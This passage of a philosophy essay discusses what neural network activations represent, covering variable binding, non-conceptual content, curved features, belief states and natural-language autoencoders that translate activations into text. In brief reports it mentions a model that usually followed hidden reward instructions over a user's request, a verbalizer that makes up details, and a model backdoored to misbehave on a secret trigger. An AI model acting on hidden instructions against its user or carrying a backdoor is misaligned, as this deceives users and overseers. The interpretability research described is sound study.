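T(PX) = P T(X)

In other words, shuffling the input only shuffles the output. Engineers add information about position so that models can distinguish "cats eat fish" from "fish eat cats". Most text generators also compute each word's vectors only from that word and the words before it. This gives the words an order, but it also means that later words never affect the vectors of earlier ones. Klein compares "To fish, you need a rod" with "To fish, you are a giant". "Fish" is a verb in the first and a noun in the second, but it has the same vectors in both because the words that show which it is come later. Klein concludes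 that such a model can't attach later words to earlier ones, which it would have to do to build a tree.

Klein admits that this isn't decisive, because a model could build a tree if each later position stored the structure of everything up to that point, though Klein sees no obvious mechanism for this. Klein says in a note that the paper is a draft and not entirely satisfactory, but stands by its general argument.

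Matching tags may be the missing mechanism. They let the network use a later word to find a particular earlier word by its tag rather than its place in the sequence, though they don't change the vector for "France" when "Bob" appears. In Wu and colleagues' programs, two variables can both take their value from a third, so the programs contain branches. A network that follows the right branch is using more structure than the order of a list provides.

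Klein could reply that the model stores information *about* a graph, as a photograph of a family tree does, but that its vectors don't have a graph's format. By Klein's own test, whether they have that format depends on whether the operations reliably respect the links. In short texts they nearly always do, as the experiments with swapped tags show. But part of the evidence supports Klein. A tag that means "second" is what one would expect in a list, and the links are unreliable in the middle of a long text. Chains of up to four steps are also much simpler than the nested phrases of ordinary sentences. The experiments are therefore a good reason to doubt that transformers are limited to lists, but not yet evidence that they build trees.

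### General rules and the language of thought

Another approach is to ask how the network processes its vectors, whatever their format. Shea (2023), in *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks*, contrasts two kinds of computation. In content-specific computation, a network has learned what to do with each kind of input, and what it does with pictures of trains is little guide to what it should do with pictures of cherries. In non-content-specific computation, the network applies the same principle whatever the input is about. Shea's example is a system that plays video games using a memory of past screens. Whatever a new screen shows, the system finds the most similar screens in memory and averages the rewards that followed them, giving more weight to closer matches.

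Shea thinks this distinction is more fundamental than whether representations have recombinable parts. It also applies to the two ways of handling the cups. The cups layer is content-specific because it has one unit for red being further left and another for blue, whereas reading the left-hand colour from a tensor product takes the same steps for any colour. Looking up a matching tag is similarly general, and tags from other tasks partly work, which suggests that real models come fairly close to this generality.

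But a general rule can ignore structure. Wu and colleagues' network started with the rule "answer with the number in the first line", which works the same way for every number and ignores the assignments. So Shea's distinction can't by itself show that a network has anything like a sentence's structure. Millière adds that in these networks the distinction is a matter of degree. Both people and language models reason more accurately about familiar, plausible subjects than about unfamiliar ones, which a purely general procedure wouldn't explain.

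Millière and Buckner describe it as still debated whether findings like these amount to a language of thought. If reusable roles and general rules for filling them are enough, the models in these experiments qualify at least in part, but so do Smolensky's matrices, which Smolensky offered as an alternative to classical symbols. The six properties that Quilty-Dunn and colleagues listed are more demanding, and the binding experiments bear on only some of them. It is more informative to go through the features of sentence structure one at a time:

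| Feature | Evidence from binding experiments | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Separate parts | Each word has its own vector, but a name and its tag share one | Present between words, absent within a vector |
| Parts that stay the same in different roles | Tags transfer between tasks with some loss, and names and values can change independently | Present to a degree |
| A reusable part for the relation | The verb partly changes the tag, and one proposal has an index for each relation | Some evidence |
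| Order within a relation | The network distinguishes "q = b" from "b = q", perhaps with help from which variable is new | Barely tested |
| Phrases within phrases | Chains of up to four steps, only partly traced | Untested |
| "Not", "or" and "if" | None | Untested |

"Untested" here describes the vehicles, not the models' abilities. The language models of 2026 can easily answer questions about who loves whom, so something in them must track the order. Tags that only mark which words belong together can't do this, because "red", "left of" and "blue" belong together in both cup scenes. A direct test would be to give a model the sentence "The red cup is to the left of the blue cup", estimate the difference between the vectors of cups that come first and second in such relations, and use it to try to swap the two cups' roles. If the model then answered every question as though the blue cup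 were on the left, and the same swap worked for "heavier than" and "behind", the model would have reusable roles for the two sides of a relation.

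## Whether activations carry content that sentences leave out

Even if a network's vectors keep track of which cup is on which side, they may carry more detail than a sentence does. The sentence "The red cup is left of the blue cup" leaves out the exact shade of red, the curve of each handle and the size of the gap between the cups. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether such detail gives human perception a special kind of content.

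### Seeing more shades than we have concepts for

In *The Varieties of Reference*, Evans gave an influential argument that experience has some content that doesn't depend on the perceiver's concepts, which philosophers call non-conceptual content. People can tell apart a huge number of shades, by some estimates millions, but have concepts such as *red* and *scarlet* for only a few of them. They can easily see the difference between two very similar reds without having a separate concept for each, so their experience seems to represent differences that their concepts don't. Christopher Peacocke made the same point about shapes, since someone can see the exact outline of a mountain and have no concept more specific than *jagged*.

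John McDowell replied in *Mind and World* (1994) that we do have concepts this fine. Someone looking at the red cup can think "the cup is that shade", and "that shade" expresses a concept as specific as the experience. McDowell accepted that a concept must be usable in later thoughts, after the person has stopped looking. Having the concept therefore includes being able to recognise the shade again, though perhaps only for a short time.

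In 2001, Sean Kelly used this requirement against McDowell. Suppose someone can tell two paint chips apart side by side but, when shown one of them a minute later, can't say which it is. The person sees the exact shade but can't recognise it again, and so lacks the concept that was supposed to explain the experience. McDowell's defenders can require the ability to last for less time, but the more briefly the ability lasts, the less it resembles a concept.

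Richard Heck objected in 2000 that McDowell's reply gets the order of explanation wrong. "That shade" picks out a particular shade because of how the cup looks to the person, so the concept can't also explain why the experience represents that shade. If odd lighting makes a red cup look orange, and "that shade" refers to the cup's real colour, then the concept doesn't capture the orange that the experience wrongly represents. If "that shade" refers to the orange that the cup appears to be, the experience must already represent orange.

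These seem to be good replies to McDowell, but they don't show that any content is beyond the reach of language. The argument concerns the perceiver's concepts, and someone else may have more precise ones. An engineer with a measuring instrument can specify a shade with three numbers, as in the colour space that Abdou and colleagues compared with language models. Similarly, a vector in a network could represent a shade for which neither the network nor its users have a word, and a sentence containing three numbers could still state that content completely.

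### Scenarios and skills

Peacocke's *A Study of Concepts* (1992) sets out a way to specify such content without using the perceiver's concepts. The method starts with a point of origin, such as the centre of the perceiver's chest, and three axes for front and back, left and right, and up and down. For every point around the origin, it specifies whether there is a surface and, if so, its colour, texture, brightness and orientation. Peacocke calls this way of filling the space a scenario. The experience is correct if the real space around the perceiver is filled in that way. Since eyesight isn't perfectly sharp, the content allows a range of slightly different ways of filling the space.

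For someone looking at the cups, a scenario specifies the exact gap between them and the shade of each. But it doesn't distinguish "red is left of blue" from "blue is right of red", because both describe the same filled space. It also can't explain why a square standing on one corner can look like a tilted square or like an upright diamond. So a scenario, like a map, is finer than a sentence in some respects and coarser in others. To handle cases like the square, Peacocke added a layer of content in which the experience represents properties such as *square* or *symmetrical*.

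Adrian Cussins applied non-conceptual content to neural networks in 1990. Classical AI began with symbols that stood for objects and properties. Cussins wanted to explain how a system could come to have concepts of objects, and he proposed describing its earlier states by what they enable it to do. Suppose a robot can reach the red cup, but only from the doorway. The description "the cup is at such a place" overstates what the robot represents, because the robot can't use that place in any other task. If it learns to reach the cup from more and more starting points, its ability depends less on its own position and becomes more like a concept of where the cup is. Cussins thought networks were well suited to this kind of development because they learn gradually and don't need symbols for objects from the start.

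The proposal is attractive for robots but harder to apply to a network that only classifies photographs or predicts text. It also describes what a network could represent, so researchers need experiments to find out what trained networks do represent.

### Features that form curves

Much interpretability research looks for a single direction in activation space for each property. In 2024, Joshua Engels, Max Tegmark and colleagues showed that some features need more than one dimension. They grouped directions found by sparse autoencoders and looked for groups whose activations formed a shape they couldn't split into independent parts. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the days of the week lay around a circle in order, and so did the months.

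A circle suits calendar arithmetic. If the seven days are evenly spaced, each step is 360/7, or about 51.4 degrees, and "two days from Monday" is a turn of about 103 degrees. The same turn takes Saturday past the end of the week to Monday. Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 such questions about days and 125 of 144 about months, while Llama 3 8B correctly answered 29 and 143. When the researchers changed only a vector's position on the circle, the answer changed nearly as much as when they replaced the whole vector, so the models were using the circle.

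Engels and colleagues also found that the activations for phrases such as "very early on Monday" fell between those for whole days. Activations can therefore represent times that have no single word in English, although a phrase can describe them.

A longer curve appears in a 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku by Wes Gurnee, Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic. To predict where a line will end in fixed-width text, the model must estimate how many characters the line contains so far. The researchers averaged the activations for each count up to 150 and found that the averages formed a curve, with 95 percent of their variation in only six dimensions.

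Arranging counts along a curve lets a linear unit respond most strongly to a count in the middle of the range. If the counts lay along a straight line, any weighted sum that was higher at 80 than at 70 would be higher still at 90, so no linear unit could respond most strongly to 80. If they lie 2 degrees apart around a circle of radius 1, the dot product of each point with the point for 80 is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 at 80 and 0.94 at 70 and 90. That peak is rather flat, but in more dimensions the curve can bend back and forth, which makes nearby counts easier to tell apart.

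Some of the model's attention heads in effect rotate the curve for the current count until it aligns with the curve for the line's width. They respond most strongly when the end of the line is near. Inserting the characters "@@" could disrupt these heads and make the model predict the wrong place for the line to end. If the heads' function is to track the line's length, this is misrepresentation.

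Sentences can state the content of both curves, as in "This line has 42 characters so far." The vector may instead mean something like "about 42, and more likely 43 than 50", but a list of probabilities can state that too. The curves differ from sentences in format, because the distances between vectors let the model compare counts without a separate symbol for each.

Models can develop such shapes without learning from language. In 2025, Michael Pearce and colleagues at the company Goodfire studied Evo 2, a model trained only on DNA sequences. They found that its vectors for different species lay on a curved surface, and that the distance between two species along this surface corresponded to how distantly they were related. No short English sentence gives all these distances, but biologists can write out an evolutionary tree with the length of every branch.

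### Beliefs about hidden causes

Sentences also tend to leave out exact degrees of uncertainty. Suppose a machine is in one of two hidden states, A or B, and prints *x* 80 percent of the time in state A and 40 percent of the time in state B. If the two states are equally likely at first and we see one *x*, the probability of A rises from 0.5 to 0.67. If the machine stays in the same state and prints another *x*, the probability rises to 0.8. "It is probably in state A" is true after both observations but doesn't distinguish them.

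Adam Shai, Paul Riechers and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on sequences from machines like this, which also changed state from one step to the next. One machine had three hidden states and printed three symbols. An ideal observer's probabilities for the three states can be plotted as a point in a triangle, and the points for all possible sequences form an intricate pattern of triangles within triangles. The researchers calculated these points and used linear regression to predict them from the network's activations. The predicted points reproduced the pattern, which emerged gradually during training, although the network was trained only to predict the next symbol.

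In an experiment with another machine, the network also represented more than the next symbol. The machine printed two random bits, then a third bit that was 0 if they matched and 1 if they didn't, and then started again. For an observer who knows where each group of three begins, the second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first bit was. But the first bit still affects what comes later. If the second bit is 0, for example, the third will equal the first. The network's activations distinguished such cases, although the researchers had to combine several layers to see the full pattern.

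It is less clear that the activations are about hidden states. Each point also corresponds to a set of probabilities for everything the machine might print later, and the experiment fits both descriptions. In 2025, Riechers, Thomas Elliott and Shai added a reason to prefer the second description. They trained networks on sequences that no ordinary machine with a finite number of hidden states can produce, but that a small model using the mathematics of quantum theory can. The networks' activations matched the states of that model. Such a state has no everyday description like "probably in A", so the content is hard to put into plain English, but a few numbers and a formula specify it exactly.

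### Translating activations into text

Researchers wrote all of these descriptions after long study of one task. A newer approach trains language models to translate activations into text automatically. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains two copies of the model under study, a verbalizer and a reconstructor. The verbalizer receives one activation vector in place of a word and writes a description of at most about 500 tokens. The reconstructor predicts the vector from the description alone.

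Both begin by training on summaries, written by another Claude model, of the passages that the vectors came from. The verbalizer then gets a higher reward the closer the reconstructor comes to the original vector, while the reconstructor trains to come closer still. The researchers measured success by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance from the mean vector)

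Like *R*², this score is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for always guessing the average. The summaries alone scored about 0.3 to 0.4, and the full training raised this to between 0.6 and 0.8.

A description can have a high FVE and still lose fine detail. Suppose a single unit outputs the signed gap between the cups, with positive values when red is on the left, and the six possible values are −0.6, −0.5, −0.4, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 metres. A description that says only which cup is on the left lets the reconstructor guess 0.5 or −0.5. The average squared error is about 0.007, compared with a variance of about 0.257, so the FVE is 0.97 even though the description leaves out the size of the gap. On the other hand, some of the variance that a description misses may be noise that represents nothing.

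Tests of behaviour are therefore more informative. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it". The verbalizer's description suggested that the model was planning to rhyme this with "rabbit". They changed the rabbit words in the description to mouse words, reconstructed vectors from both versions, and added the difference to the model's activation. When the added difference was large enough, the model stopped writing "rabbit", but the change worked cleanly only about half the time. Replacing the activation with the vector reconstructed from the edited description had no effect on Opus 4.6, though it worked on the older Claude Haiku 3.5 at a different layer.

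In another test, a user asked for an odd number while hidden instructions gave a reward for even ones, and the model usually produced an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description and applying the difference made odd numbers much more common. Because the edit didn't mention any new number, this test is better evidence than the couplet was that the description had captured what the model represented about its situation.

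The verbalizer also makes things up. For a passage on Korean history, it named a historical source that the passage didn't mention. Its claims about a passage's general theme were true more often than its claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred at neighbouring words were more reliable. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even as reconstruction improved. This is a serious problem for studying fine-grained content, because the tool is least reliable about details. False details about the model's internal state are also harder to catch, because there is no passage to check them against.

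Other tools, such as the Jacobian lens, give shorter readings. The lens estimates how a middle layer's activations affect the model's later output and gives the result as a list of words. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe and improve it in *Circuits Updates*. Some positions in a text add noise to the estimate. The improved version sorts activations into clusters, makes a separate estimate for each, and mostly discards the clusters that give poor readings. It finds the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably. But a list of words can't distinguish the two arrangements of the cups, so this format leaves out part of what the model must represent.

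These tools are already in practical use. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from trying to explain networks completely to safety work that could produce benefits within 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that inspect a model's activations directly.

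### Why a description loses detail

When a description leaves out something that an activation carries, the verbalizer, the model that writes the description, may not be good enough. Evidence suggests that this is part of the explanation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that reconstruction improved roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training steps, so longer training would probably recover more. *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* argues that the original descriptions are mostly made up and that a different reward largely fixes this. If so, much of the fault lay in how the verbalizer was trained, since the activations were the same under both rewards.

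The initial summaries, which came from a model prompted to imagine what another model would be thinking, may also influence what the verbalizer describes. A good score doesn't rule out this bias. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that an autoencoder for a Qwen model explained 70 percent of the variance with the usual instructions for these summaries and only 20,000 documents.

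A description may also be too short. Suppose an activation vector has 4,096 numbers stored in 16 bits each, for a total of 65,536 bits. If a vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, each token can convey at most about 16.6 bits, so a 500-token description can convey at most about 8,300 bits, or an eighth of the total. About 4,000 tokens would be enough to identify every possible vector. Most of these differences probably don't matter to the model, so a useful description could be much shorter. But length does seem to matter in practice. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues condensed the descriptions to two or three sentences, reconstruction became much worse, whereas paraphrasing them or translating them into French had little effect.

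The paraphrase result also matters because four thousand tokens could identify a vector by encoding its numbers, without telling a reader anything about what the vector represents. Since the descriptions still worked in French, the reconstructor was mostly relying on their ordinary meaning and not on such a code.

It is much harder to show that no sentence, however long, could state a content. One argument is that there are more real numbers than sentences, since a language with a finite alphabet has only as many sentences as there are whole numbers. If a state could represent any length exactly, some of the lengths it could represent would have no sentence of their own. This argument doesn't apply to networks on digital computers, which have only a finite number of possible activation vectors. It might not apply to brains either, since noise limits how precisely a neuron's activity can represent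 anything.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the possibility that some information is "unverbalizable" for the model. Their example is a model trained to misbehave in response to a secret trigger. The model may be unable to describe the trigger even though other methods can detect it. But if the trigger is a particular phrase, the researchers who chose it can describe it in one sentence, so the model's failure would show a limit on its access to its own states, not on language. The tool that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use also can't report the shape of a set of activations, because it reads one vector at a time. But people have described the weekday circle in English, so language can express such a shape even though the tool can't.

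### Concepts that people lack

A sentence can also leave out content because nobody yet has the concept needed to state it. This could happen often with networks if their contents are partly alien, as suggested by Coelho Mollo and Millière. They add that the best theory of content for networks may differ substantially from theories developed for animals and people.

Some recent evidence suggests that activations with content that sentences leave out are less common than one might expect, at least in language models. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, whose work is discussed in *I Can See Everything*, estimates from preliminary audits of the model Qwen3-32B that if each neuron's positive and negative activity are counted as separate cases, about 90 percent of cases have one main job. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons partly by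 automatically written descriptions. The descriptions were accurate enough that the selected neurons detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, though usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples.

A description of a neuron can be useful and still miss part of the neuron's content. A neuron described as "harmful text" might respond to a category that only overlaps with what people call harmful, and its apparent mistakes might be correct responses to that category. A researcher looking for a neuron's main function is also likely to settle on a familiar one. To find an unfamiliar concept, researchers would have to test whether something other than the obvious label predicts the apparent mistakes.

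The clearest attempt to do this used AlphaZero, a network that learned chess by playing against itself and had never seen any text. In work first reported in 2023, Lisa Schut, Been Kim and colleagues looked for directions in AlphaZero's activation space that separated its preferred continuations from worse ones. They kept the directions that another network could learn from examples and that didn't fit well with the patterns in human games. They then showed four top grandmasters positions that illustrated these directions, together with AlphaZero's moves. All four did better on new positions afterwards.

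The study had only four players, and practice may explain some of their improvement. But the result suggests that people can learn at least part of what such a direction represents. The players learned it from examples, without a definition, much as someone learns which shade "that shade" refers to by looking at the cup. The grandmasters could then name the pattern, and other players who had seen the examples would understand sentences that used the name. Chalmers expects our descriptions of AI systems to develop in a similar way, as researchers replace everyday categories such as belief and desire with more precise ones.
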